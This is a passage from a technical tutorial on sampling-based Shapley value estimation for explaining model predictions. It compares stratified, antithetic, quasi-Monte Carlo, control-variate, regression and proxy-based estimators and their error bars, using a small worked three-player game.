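$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{b=1}^{m_k}\big[v(S_{k,b}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{k,b})\big]$$

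where the m_k coalitions S_{k,b} are random sets of k other players. It is unbiased however the samples are divided among the strata, provided that each stratum gets at least one. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) explains the gain by the similarity of the contributions within a stratum, since only the variation inside the strata still causes error.

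Player 1's three strata have means 4, 7 and 13 and variances 0, 9 and 0. Of the total variance of 17, the differences between the means account for 14 and the variation inside the strata for 3. With n contributions divided equally, the middle stratum gets n/3 of them, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{3^2}\cdot\frac{9}{n/3} = \frac{3}{n}$$

compared with 17/n for independent sampling. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes each stratum's sample size proportional to its standard deviation. Here it would spend practically everything on the middle position, and the variance falls to 1/n.

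Someone who wants to use Neyman allocation has to know the standard deviations first. The methods in the literature differ mainly in how they get around this:

- Maleki and colleagues, who introduced stratification for Shapley values, assume a range for the contributions in each stratum and derive the sample sizes from Hoeffding's bound.
- Castro and colleagues (2017) sample in two stages, in the spirit of Neyman allocation. They make a separate stratum for every combination of player and position.
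- Wu and colleagues work on data valuation, where they can bound the variance in each stratum by a function of the coalition's size. They prove that their estimator's variance is never larger than that of permutation sampling.
- Burgess and Chapman (2021) choose the next stratum after each sample, using an error bound of the empirical Bernstein type.

An empirical Bernstein bound has one term that depends on the sample variance and another that depends on the range of the contributions and shrinks as samples accumulate. Because of the range term, a stratum can still be sampled again even if its first few samples happen to be equal. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) and Wu and colleagues both mention that choosing the next stratum after every sample takes extra computation, but this hardly matters when each evaluation runs a large neural network.

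The larger drawback is that stratified samples do not share passes, so each contribution takes two evaluations, as under the adaptive rule that samples players separately. The version by Castro and colleagues has d² strata. Estimating a variance takes at least two samples per stratum, so this version needs at least 2d² contributions before it can use the variances to allocate samples. For 256 image tiles that is 131,072 contributions, or 262,144 evaluations, about ten times as many as 100 full passes require.

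Rotating an ordering avoids some of this computation. The orderings (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) put every player in every position exactly once, and each is an ordinary full pass. In the running game, player 1's average over such a set is either 7 or 9, so its variance is 1 for three orderings, equal to the 3/n of equal allocation. Player 3's average is 1 in both possible sets. But a complete set takes d orderings, so 256 players require 65,792 evaluations.

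### Spreading the orderings out

An ordering and its reverse are as different as two orderings can be. Mitchell and colleagues extend this idea to larger sets by looking for sets whose orderings are well spread out. They borrow from quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random points with more evenly spaced ones.

This requires a measure of similarity. For two orderings, count the pairs of players that they put in opposite relative order, and call this number D. It is 0 for identical orderings and d(d − 1)/2 for an ordering and its reverse. The Mallows kernel turns D into a similarity between 0 and 1:

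$$K = \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{D}{d(d-1)/2}\right)$$

Mitchell and colleagues set λ to 4. *Kernel herding* then builds the sample one ordering at a time, each time adding the ordering with the lowest total similarity to those already chosen. Searching all d! orderings is impossible, so they draw 25 random candidates at each step and keep the best. In theory the error can fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

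*Sequential Bayesian quadrature* uses the same kernel but treats a player's contribution as an unknown smooth function of the ordering. At each step, it adds the ordering that most reduces uncertainty about the function's average, and it weights the chosen orderings unequally. The weights need not sum to 1, so the resulting values may not satisfy efficiency.

Both methods slow down as the sample size n grows, because they compare every candidate with all earlier choices. Their running times grow as n² and n³, respectively.

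A geometric approach is faster. If each player gets a random score from a normal distribution, sorting the players by score gives a uniformly random ordering. The list of scores is a direction in space, and the opposite direction gives the reverse ordering. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ordering, so only d − 1 dimensions matter. The *orthogonal spherical codes* method draws d − 1 random directions at right angles to each other and converts each one and its opposite into orderings, for a total of 2(d − 1). Each direction on its own is still uniformly random, so the estimate stays unbiased.

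With three players, the directions form a circle, and the six orderings divide it into 60-degree arcs. Two directions at right angles always fall in arcs belonging to different reversed pairs, so a set of four orderings contains two different pairs out of the three. The variance for player 1 is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for two independent pairs and 4.25 for four independent orderings.

*Sobol permutations* start from a Sobol sequence, a standard list of points that fill a cube more evenly than random points do. The method maps these points onto a sphere, then sorts each point's coordinates to get an ordering.

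### What the experiments found

Mitchell and colleagues compared the methods on six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 columns. They trained boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, and explained ten rows of each dataset using 100 background rows. They repeated each estimate 25 times.

Antithetic sampling had the lowest error of the older methods in every experiment. The others were independent orderings, the stratified method of Castro and colleagues, and two versions of a method based on Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension. The comparison excludes stratification on the two datasets with the most features because of that method's 2d² minimum.

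Owen's method includes each of the other players with probability q, finds the player's average contribution e(q), and averages e(q) over q from 0 to 1. For player 1 in the running game, e(q) = 4 + 6q + 3q², whose average is 8. Mitchell and colleagues evaluated e(q) at fixed, evenly spaced values of q and joined the results with straight lines to estimate the average. With q at 0, ½ and 1, this gives 8.125, and more sampling at those three points cannot remove the error of 0.125.

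If anything, the comparison favored stratification, because it counted marginal contributions instead of evaluations. A stratified contribution requires nearly twice as many evaluations as one from a full pass.

Antithetic sampling was then the baseline for the newer methods. Orthogonal codes were about as accurate as antithetic sampling for small samples and more accurate on all six datasets as the samples grew. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on the datasets with 8 and 10 columns but were less accurate than antithetic sampling on those with 90 and 107. Sobol permutations were less accurate than the baseline on four of the six. Results for a small neural network were similar, with orthogonal codes again consistently more accurate than antithetic sampling.

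The ranking was different for images. Sobol permutations had the lowest estimated error on all eight ImageNet pictures tested, each divided into 256 tiles and explained with 100 orderings. The other new methods were not clearly better than antithetic sampling. Because exact values are not available for this network, the estimated error is the scatter of 25 runs around their mean, which would miss any bias common to all the runs. Eight pictures and one network are also limited evidence for preferring Sobol permutations on images in general.

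Some methods are impractical because they take too long to generate the orderings. For 1,000 orderings of 200 players on one processor thread, herding took 242 seconds, Sobol permutations 2 seconds, orthogonal codes 0.6 seconds and antithetic sampling under 0.01 seconds. Bayesian quadrature was left out at this size because it was too slow. At the speed measured for the image classifier, 242 seconds is enough to run about 775 more orderings, so herding would have to cut the variance by more than 40% to match the accuracy gained from those extra orderings.

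Herding is unlikely to do so with that many players. Mitchell and colleagues also computed the *discrepancy* of each set of orderings, a measure of unevenness that is proportional to the worst-case error. For 1,000 orderings of ten players, herding lowered the discrepancy from 0.027 to 0.013. For 200 players, herding lowered it only from 0.027 to 0.026, while orthogonal codes and Sobol permutations both reached 0.023.

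A set of orderings depends only on the number of players, so one can generate it once and reuse it for every prediction. Randomly relabelling the players before each use preserves the spacing between orderings and makes each ordering uniformly random. This makes herding more practical for small games that must be explained many times.

### Correcting the estimate with a simpler model

*Control variates* leave the choice of orderings alone and correct the result afterwards. The idea is to run the same orderings on a simpler model whose exact Shapley values are known. If the sample overestimates a player's value in the simple model, it probably overestimates it in the real one too. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, subtract a multiple c of the known error:

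$$\tilde\phi_i = \hat\phi_i - c\,\big(\hat\phi_i^{\text{simple}} - \phi_i^{\text{simple}}\big)$$

For any fixed c, the correction averages to zero, so it adds no bias. The best c is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the simple one. This choice multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the two estimates. In practice, one estimates c from the recorded contributions.

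For the running game, the simple model can be the same game without its three-way effect, which has exact values of 7, 5 and 0. Player 1 contributes either 4 or 10 in the simple game, so the best c is 4/3 and ρ² is 16/17. In the ordering 2, 3, 1, player 1 contributes 13 in the real game and 10 in the simple one, which is 3 above its known value of 7. The corrected estimate is 13 − (4/3 × 3) = 9, much closer to the true value of 8. Over all orderings, player 1's variance falls from 17 to 1. Player 3's estimate doesn't improve, because its contribution to the simple game is always 0 and so the correction is too.

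Goldwasser and Hooker build their simple model from the slopes and curvatures of the real one at the input x, a second-order Taylor expansion. With the marginal value function, its Shapley values have a closed form:

$$\phi_j^{\text{simple}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_j - \mu_j) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\big[(x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k) + C_{jk}\big]$$

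Here μ is the average row and C is the covariance matrix of the features. The derivatives are needed only once per input, and evaluating the expansion takes little compute. Random forests have no useful derivatives, so the method instead uses the change in output when a feature moves by one standard deviation. The version for the conditional value function uses a first-order expansion and assumes normally distributed features. It needs a large calculation in advance, but the result can be reused for every later input.

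They tested the method on one simulated and four public datasets, explaining 40 inputs from each dataset 50 times with 1,000 sampled coalitions. In some cases the variance fell by as much as 90% for dozens of features, and the ranking of the features became noticeably more consistent. A 90% reduction is a best case. It has the same effect as taking ten times as many samples, and requires a correlation of about 0.95 with the simple model. A model that curves sharply between x and the background rows will correlate less with its expansion.

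Goldwasser and Hooker expect control variates to add to the gains from antithetic sampling. The second-order version adds nothing when the background is fixed and orderings are sampled in reversed pairs. It approximates the model with a quadratic function, which has no interactions above order two, so each pair already gives the quadratic's exact Shapley values and leaves no error to subtract. Control variates can still help when the hidden features are filled with fresh random draws, because the approximation is evaluated on the same draws.

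At a budget of 600 evaluations, without caching, the methods compare as follows on the running game:

| Method | Sum of the three players' variances |
|---|---|
| Independent orderings | 0.24 |
| Stratified by position, equal allocation | 0.06 |
| Rotated orderings | 0.04 |
| Control variate without the three-way effect | 0.027 |
| Ordering and reverse | 0.02 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation with known variances | 0.014 |
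| Orthogonal codes | 0.01 |

Some of these methods look better in this example than they would with more than three players. Stratification needs only nine strata here, and an orthogonal set covers two thirds of all possible orderings.

### What the software does

Antithetic sampling is already built into the common packages. SHAP's current documentation lists a permutation explainer with a limit on evaluations per row (`max_evals`), a random seed, and an older interface that takes a number of permutations instead. An older copy of the documentation gives a default of 10 permutations and 2(d + 1) evaluations per cycle, which covers one pass and its reverse. With 20 features and 100 background rows, ten cycles take 42,000 model calls. In the running game, ten cycles would give every player's estimate a standard error of 0.22, which is small relative to player 1's value but more than a fifth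 of player 3's. Defaults can change between versions, so it is safer to set the number of evaluations explicitly and report it.

ModelOriented, which publishes R packages for explaining models, describes the same scheme in more detail. The procedure starts with all features present, switches them off one at a time, and then switches them back on in the same order. Switching features off in a given order is equivalent to adding them in the reverse order, so the procedure covers both directions in 2d + 1 evaluations. The R function *permshap* computes exact values for up to eight features by default. Above that, it keeps sampling until the values are precise enough and reports their standard errors. According to ModelOriented, the Python package samples in a similar way but without standard errors or early stopping, although the older SHAP interface lists an `error_bounds` option that is off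 by default. ModelOriented has also removed unpaired sampling from its version of KernelSHAP.

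## Reusing every evaluation and fitting a proxy model

In the ordering 2, 3, 1 of the running game, permutation sampling evaluates the coalition {2, 3} and uses its value in the estimates for player 3, who has just joined, and player 1, who joins next. The value doesn't affect player 2's estimate, even though player 2 is in the coalition. With 256 image tiles as players, each evaluation contributes to two estimates and leaves the other 254 unchanged, whichever orderings we choose.

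Estimators that sample coalitions instead of orderings can use each coalition's value to estimate every player's Shapley value. This reuse alone often makes the estimates noisier. It works much better with a *proxy model*, a simple function that is fitted to the sampled values and whose Shapley values are quick to compute.

### One coalition, every player

Splitting each marginal contribution in the coalition formula into its two terms gives

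$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} w_{|S|-1}\,v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_{|S|}\,v(S), \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}$$

Every coalition now appears in the sum for every player, with a plus sign for members and a minus sign for the others. *Maximum sample reuse* (MSR) draws m coalitions at random, with probability q(S) of drawing S each time, and averages the corresponding terms:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S\ \text{drawn}} \frac{v(S)}{q(S)}\Big(w_{|S|-1}\,\mathbb{1}[i \in S] - w_{|S|}\,\mathbb{1}[i \notin S]\Big)$$

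Dividing by q(S) corrects for sampling some coalitions more often than others, so the estimate is unbiased. Wang and Jia introduced MSR for Banzhaf values in 2023, and the same formula works for Shapley values with different weights.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) explains that the weakness of MSR is its variance. The error of permutation sampling depends on the differences in value between neighbouring coalitions, while the error of MSR depends on the squares of the values themselves, which are usually much larger.

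Suppose that, in the running game, MSR draws each coalition size from 0 to 3 equally often, then picks a random coalition of that size. With 600 evaluations, the variances of the three estimates sum to 0.95, about four times the 0.24 from independent orderings. The running game favours MSR because it leaves out the 20% average prediction. Adding it back doesn't affect permutation sampling, but it raises MSR's total to 15.3. The standard error for player 1, whose value is 8, is then 2.2.

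SVARM, a method by Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, is not sensitive to such a shift. It estimates two averages for each player, the weighted average value of the coalitions with the player and of those without. For player 1 these are 9 and 1, and the difference is the Shapley value. The method alternates between two distributions:

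$$P^+(S) = \frac{1}{|S|\binom{d}{|S|}H_d}, \qquad P^-(S) = \frac{1}{(d-|S|)\binom{d}{|S|}H_d}, \qquad H_d = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1d$$

A coalition drawn from P⁺ updates the "with" average of every member, and one drawn from P⁻ updates the "without" average of every non-member. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that no other pair of distributions gives all these averages the right weights. Adding a constant to v raises both averages equally, so it cancels in their difference.

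With 256 players, a coalition from P⁺ has about 42 members on average, so one evaluation updates 42 players instead of two. A refinement called Stratified SVARM updates all 256. It keeps a separate average for each coalition size, so any coalition updates exactly one of each player's averages, whether the player is in it or not. This takes more memory, because the method must store about 2d² averages.

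For bounded v, the variance of SVARM is at most of order (log d)/(m − d), compared with d/m for permutation sampling. SVARM's bound is much smaller when d is large, but both bounds describe the worst case, in which single contributions are as large as v itself. When a prediction depends a little on each of several hundred features, most marginal contributions are small, which lowers the variance of permutation sampling but not that of SVARM. In the running game, SVARM's variances sum to about 0.84 at 600 evaluations. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues with about 100 evaluations per player, SVARM was less accurate than permutation sampling on six of eight models.

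### Subtracting what is already known

The variance of MSR grows with the square of v, so making v smaller reduces it. As with control variates, one can subtract any game with known Shapley values, estimate the Shapley values of the remaining game, and add the known values back.

The easiest function to subtract from v is a constant, because its Shapley values are all zero. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, show that the best constant is the average of v over the sampled coalitions, which their algorithm estimates as it samples. The algorithm evaluates the empty and full coalitions once each, then samples only coalitions in between, choosing size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)). In the running game, this reduces the sum of the variances at 600 evaluations to about 0.10, with or without the extra 20 points. Pairing each coalition with its complement also cancels any constant,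 so naively using both techniques gains nothing over pairing alone. The way to combine them is to run Adalina on the odd part of v.

Adalina stores only a few numbers per player, so its memory grows in proportion to d. This hardly matters when the players are image tiles, but with 100,000 training examples as players, a method that stores d² numbers needs about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per number.

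The method also comes with a guarantee. If |v| never exceeds a fixed constant, a number of evaluations of order

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

is enough for the whole vector of estimates to lie within Euclidean distance ε of the exact one, with probability at least 1 − δ. Earlier analyses bounded each player's error separately and then added up the failure probabilities, which introduces an extra factor of log d. Li and colleagues avoid this by bounding the error of the vector as a whole. The constants are large, though. For 256 players, |v| ≤ 1, 95% probability and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 per player, their theorem asks for about 14 million evaluations. Like Hoeffding's bound, it is useful for comparing algorithms and much too pessimistic for setting a budget.

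In experiments on boosted trees with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina did consistently well on weighted Banzhaf values and other relatives of the Shapley value. On the Shapley value itself, an unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly better. That version can subtract a multiple of the coalition's size instead of a constant, because all players are interchangeable in a game that depends only on size, so their Shapley values are known. Li and colleagues suspect that a multiple of size fits typical games better than a constant does.

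### A fitted proxy and its correction

The same reasoning suggests subtracting as much of v as possible, which a fitted proxy can do. Suppose a proxy for the running game captures everything except the three-way effect. It gives 4 for player 1, 2 for player 2 and another 6 when both are present, so its exact Shapley values are 7, 5 and 0. The *residual game*, v minus the proxy, is 3 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise, so each player's value in it is 1. MSR's estimates for the residual game therefore average 1 for each player, and adding them to the proxy's values recovers 8, 6 and 1 on average.

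The estimate is also much less noisy, because the residual is zero for seven of the eight coalitions. At 600 evaluations the variances sum to 0.015, compared with 0.95 for MSR on v itself. (In this game one could even get the correction exactly, by evaluating the full coalition once. In larger games the residual is spread over many coalitions and has to be sampled.)

RegressionMSR, the estimator of Witter and colleagues, turns this into a general procedure:

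1. Sample m coalitions, evaluate them, and split them at random into k parts.
2. For each part, fit a proxy to the coalitions in all the other parts.
3. Compute the proxy's exact Shapley values, and add an MSR estimate of the residual game based on the part left out.
4. Average the k results.

The splitting keeps the estimate unbiased, because a flexible proxy closely fits the coalitions it was trained on and its residuals on them would be misleadingly small. The proxy can be any function whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Witter and colleagues tried linear functions and boosted trees, and the trees did best when there were enough samples to fit them well. With 40 evaluations per player, the version with trees had an average error 2.6 times lower than LeverageSHAP, the most accurate earlier method.

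Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use the same coalitions for the fit and the correction instead of splitting them. The estimates are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, but the researchers found them to be substantially more accurate, presumably because both steps have more data.

Suppose we leave out the correction and fit a function with single-player and pair terms to the running game by ordinary least squares, using all eight coalitions. The fit cannot reproduce the three-way effect, but it absorbs part of it into the other terms. The fitted function's Shapley values are 7.75, 5.75 and 0.75, which are the game's Banzhaf values, and each is 0.25 too low. A larger budget could not remove this error, because every coalition has already been evaluated. Boosted trees have the same problem less obviously, since trees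 of limited size will usually miss some part of v.

ProxySPEX is an uncorrected proxy of this kind. It fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions, converts them into a sum of parity functions, and computes the attributions from that sum. It does well when evaluations are scarce, because the trees capture the few large effects quickly and the bias is still small compared with the sampling noise. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) reports that it is more accurate than KernelSHAP at budgets below five evaluations per player and about as accurate above that. In the OddSHAP tests, at about 100 evaluations per player, adding the MSR correction to a tree proxy reduced the mean squared error by a factor of between 1.4 and 12 on all eight models.

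The correction is less dependable for estimating interactions between players than for estimating Shapley values. Thies and colleagues show that its variance bound for interactions grows steeply with the number of players and the interaction order. They recommend using it for interactions mainly when there are fewer than 30 players.

### The Shapley value as a regression

The quadratic proxy was biased because we fitted it by ordinary least squares, which weights all coalitions equally and does not force the proxy to equal v on the empty and full coalitions. Using suitable weights and adding that constraint removes the bias.

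Charnes and colleagues proved this for linear functions in 1988. Among all vectors x whose entries sum to v(N) − v(∅), the Shapley values are the one that minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu_{|S|}\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\Big)^2, \qquad \mu_\ell = \frac{1}{\ell\,(d-\ell)\binom{d}{\ell}}$$

The condition on the sum is the efficiency property. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

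With three players all six weights are equal, so we can check the result by hand. For the values 8, 6 and 1, the squared errors over the six coalitions sum to 87. Moving one unit from player 1 to player 2 raises the sum to 91. The linear function's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even though the function describes this game poorly. For example, it predicts 8 for player 1 alone, when the true value is 4.

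KernelSHAP solves this regression on a random sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to μ. LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), samples all coalition sizes equally often and corrects for this in the weights. The name refers to a coalition's *leverage score*, which measures how much it can influence the fit. Both methods give the exact Shapley values if the players' effects simply add up, and otherwise approach them as the sample approaches all 2^d coalitions.

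### Adding interactions to the fit

In the full regression it doesn't matter that a linear function fits badly. In a sampled regression it does, because large errors make the coefficients depend on which coalitions happened to be drawn. PolySHAP therefore adds interaction terms to the regression. For each chosen set T of two or more players there is an extra coefficient, which counts only when all of T is present. The weights stay the same, and all the coefficients together must sum to v(N) − v(∅). Each interaction coefficient is then split evenly among its players:

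$$\hat\phi_i = \hat a_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\hat a_T}{|T|}$$

Here â_i is player i's own coefficient. When the regression covers all coalitions, this gives the exact Shapley values for any choice of interaction terms, even if v contains interactions that the polynomial leaves out. This is because the linear fit is a projection of v onto the linear functions that satisfy the constraint, and projecting v onto a larger space first does not change the result.

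For the running game, the linear fit and the fit with all pair terms are:

| Coalition | v | Linear fit | Fit with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 8 | 3.5 |
| {2} | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 12 | 14 | 12.5 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Everyone | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | | **87** | **1.5** |

The second fit has coefficients 3.5, 1.5 and −0.5 for the single players, 7.5 for players 1 and 2 together, and 1.5 for each of the other two pairs. Player 1's value is 3.5 + 7.5/2 + 1.5/2 = 8. The values for players 2 and 3 are 6 and 1, even though the function has no three-way term. The same kind of function gave 7.75, 5.75 and 0.75 when fitted by ordinary least squares.

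Fitting interactions is difficult because there are so many terms. Sixty players form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, so a fit with all terms up to order three has 36,050 coefficients and needs more evaluations than that. The solving time grows with the number of evaluations times the square of the number of coefficients. When each coalition is sampled together with its complement, adding all the pair terms does not change the estimated Shapley values, so the fit must include triples before interactions can improve the estimates.

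### OddSHAP: choosing which interactions to fit

OddSHAP makes the regression smaller by dropping all terms that cannot affect the Shapley values and using boosted trees to predict which of the remaining terms matter.

1. **Sample in pairs.** Draw coalitions with all sizes equally likely, and evaluate each one and its complement. The two values together give the odd part of v, which is all that the Shapley values depend on.
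2. **Search for interactions.** Fit boosted trees to the m sampled values and convert them into parity functions, as ProxySPEX does. Among the parity functions of three, five or more players (always an odd number), keep those with the largest coefficients. By default OddSHAP keeps enough of them to make one coefficient for every ten evaluations, counting the d single-player terms.
3. **Solve the regression.** Fit the single-player terms and the selected interactions to the odd part, with the weights μ and the efficiency constraint. Because each pair of coalitions supplies one odd value, the regression has only m/2 rows.

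If β_T is the fitted coefficient of the parity function for the set T, the Shapley values are

$$\hat\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

The running game has eight parity coefficients. The four odd ones are −3.875, −2.875 and −0.375 for the single players and −0.375 for all three together. Player 1's Shapley value is 2 × (3.875 + 0.375/3) = 8.

OddSHAP uses the trees only to choose the terms and fits the coefficients by regression, which protects it against the bias of an uncorrected proxy. If the trees miss an important interaction, the regression fits less well and the estimates are noisier, but they still converge to the right values as the sample approaches all coalitions.

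Fumagalli and colleagues tested how much the interactions help by varying their number at a fixed budget of 10,000 evaluations. They compared OddSHAP with LeverageSHAP, which is equivalent to OddSHAP without interactions. At the default setting of about 1,000 coefficients, OddSHAP's mean squared error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every model, and 62 times lower on a model trained on breast-cancer data with 30 features. These reductions correspond to typical errors about 2.4 and 8 times smaller. With too many interactions, the regression overfitted and lost part of the gain.

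Six of the eight models in these tests were boosted trees, which may favor a search that also uses boosted trees. Results for the image and text models improved at least sixfold too, but those models had only 16 and 14 players. For the text model, 10,000 evaluations cover 61% of all 16,384 coalitions, at which point it makes more sense to evaluate the rest and compute the exact values. The results for tabular models with 60 to 101 features are better evidence of performance in games that need estimation.

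At the default setting, the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the budget m. Solving the regression takes time proportional to the number of rows times the square of the number of coefficients, so the running time is cubic in m. With 10,000 evaluations, this is about 5,000 × 1,000², or five billion operations, which take seconds on current hardware. With 100,000 evaluations, the number of operations is a thousand times larger, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for large budgets.

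When m is below 10d, the budget is too small for ten evaluations per coefficient, even with only the single-player terms. OddSHAP then skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees, an uncorrected proxy. For 256 image tiles, this happens below 2,560 evaluations. In that range OddSHAP performed about as well as RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP, so it has an advantage only at larger budgets.

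### When a single evaluation is very expensive

In some games each evaluation means training a model from scratch, for instance when the players are training examples or hyperparameters. Only a few hundred evaluations may then be feasible, so it helps to choose each coalition carefully.

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *Gaussian process*, a proxy that predicts v for every coalition and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and learns from the data how much each player's presence matters for this similarity. Because the Shapley values are weighted sums of the coalition values, the uncertainty about v directly determines the uncertainty about them. At each step, the method evaluates the coalition with the highest *expected information gain*, the one expected to reduce the uncertainty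 about the Shapley values the most, and then updates the Gaussian process.

The running game shows why this can save evaluations. Adding player 3 changes nothing for the coalitions ∅, {1} and {2}. After a few such results, the process will treat {1} and {1, 3} as near duplicates and evaluate other coalitions instead. KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP cannot do this, because they don't distinguish between coalitions of the same size. This carries some risk, because player 3 matters when players 1 and 2 are both present. The estimates still become exact if the method evaluates all the coalitions.

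Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, using at most 512 evaluations. The games included feature importance, data valuation, hyperparameter importance and explanations of single predictions. ShaplEIG had the best overall accuracy. Other established methods beat it only slightly and over short ranges of the evaluation budget, and only RegressionMSR was sometimes competitive.

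They also ran the same Gaussian process with other ways of choosing coalitions, to test whether the choice mattered or only the Gaussian process did. Sampling by leverage scores sometimes did almost as well as their method. Always evaluating the coalition with the most uncertain value was often worse than choosing at random, since evaluating such a coalition can still reveal little about the Shapley values. On the large games that explain single predictions, some of these variants were slightly ahead during the first 100 evaluations.

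The method takes a lot of computation, mostly for refitting the Gaussian process. This took at most about two minutes per step with up to 16 players, and at most about 25 minutes with up to 100. For the larger games, Rundel and colleagues refitted only at some of the steps. Two minutes is enough for about 77,000 ordinary evaluations at the speed Mitchell and colleagues measured for their image classifier. But if each evaluation takes an hour of training, two minutes of planning add about 3% to the running time.

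## Putting error bars on the values and on the ranking

Suppose an explanation gives the loan amount a value of 0.08 and the duration a value of 0.06. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, another run could easily rank the duration first. Readers can't see this from the two values alone, so each estimate needs an error bar, and any claim about the order of the features needs a separate test.

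### Intervals from recorded contributions

For permutation sampling, the interval comes from the contributions recorded in each ordering. If a player's contributions are x₁, …, xₙ and their average is $\hat\phi$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat\phi \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k - \hat\phi)^2$$

Suppose we sample 100 orderings of the running game, and player 1 contributes 4 in 52 of them, 10 in another 15 and 13 in the remaining 33. The average is 7.87, s is 4.16 and the standard error is 0.42. The interval runs from 7.05 to 8.69, which includes the exact value of 8.

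The factor 1.96 applies to one player and a large sample. It should be 2.26 with only ten measurements and 2.78 with five, because s is then uncertain too. Covering 20 players at once with 95% confidence requires dividing the 5% by 20, as for sample sizes, which raises the large-sample factor to 3.02.

The formula also assumes independent measurements, and an ordering and its reverse are not independent. With such pairs, the formula should be applied to the n/2 averages of a player's two contributions within each pair. With 50 pairs, player 1's standard error is about 0.10. Treating the same 100 contributions as independent gives 0.41, which makes the interval about four times too wide. When the contributions within a pair are positively correlated, as in majority voting, assuming independence instead makes the interval too narrow, by a factor of up to √2.

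The unit for computing error bars is a complete set of d orderings for rotated orderings and a set of 2(d − 1) orderings for orthogonal spherical codes. With 256 players, one orthogonal set takes 131,070 evaluations, and an error bar requires several sets. Maximum sample reuse averages one term per coalition, so its unit is a single coalition.

### Intervals for regression estimators

KernelSHAP and its relatives solve one regression for all players, so there are no separate contributions to compare. The simplest way to get error bars is to run the whole estimator several times with different random seeds and measure how much the estimates vary. This works for any estimator, but ten full runs take ten times as much computation as one.

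Covert and Lee get the same information from a single run. They divide the sampled coalitions into batches of size b and solve a small regression for each batch, while also solving the full regression on all m coalitions. If the variance falls in proportion to 1/m, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_m) \approx \frac{b}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_b)$$

Suppose 10,000 coalitions are split into 20 batches of 500, and a player's 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the full estimate is then 0.05 × √(500/10,000) ≈ 0.011. With 20 batches, this standard error is uncertain by about 16%. Each batch needs at least as many coalitions as there are players, or its regression has no unique solution.

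Covert and Lee could not prove that KernelSHAP's variance falls as 1/m, but the variance times the number of samples stayed roughly constant on three datasets. The 1/m rate is less plausible for OddSHAP, which adds interaction terms as the budget grows. OddSHAP would fit a cruder model to a small batch than to the full sample, so the formula would probably overstate the error.

Covert and Lee did prove the rate for their unbiased version of KernelSHAP, whose variance has a formula that can be estimated during sampling. But on four datasets the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy, so the original with an approximate error bar is the better choice.

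The *bootstrap* makes no assumption about the rate. It draws m coalitions with replacement from the m already evaluated, solves the regression again, repeats this a few hundred times, and takes the standard deviation of the results. If the coalitions came in complementary pairs, it draws whole pairs. It needs no new model calls, only new regressions. These take almost no time for 20 features, but hundreds of fits with 1,000 coefficients each take a while.

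Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, take a Bayesian approach. Their method, BayesSHAP, treats the gap between v and the fitted linear function as random noise with a normal distribution. The Shapley values then have a probability distribution of their own, centred on the regression estimate, and the method returns a range that contains each value with 95% probability. It also predicts how many more coalitions one needs for an interval of ±W, given the m₀ already evaluated:

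$$\text{coalitions still needed} = \frac{4\,s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - m_0$$

Here s² is the weighted average of the squared gaps and $\bar\pi$ is the average regression weight. If v typically differs from the linear fit by 0.1, an interval of ±0.02 takes about 384 coalitions in total, or 284 more after the first 100. (Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in their formula it is half the width. Using the full width by mistake would give a quarter of the coalitions required.)

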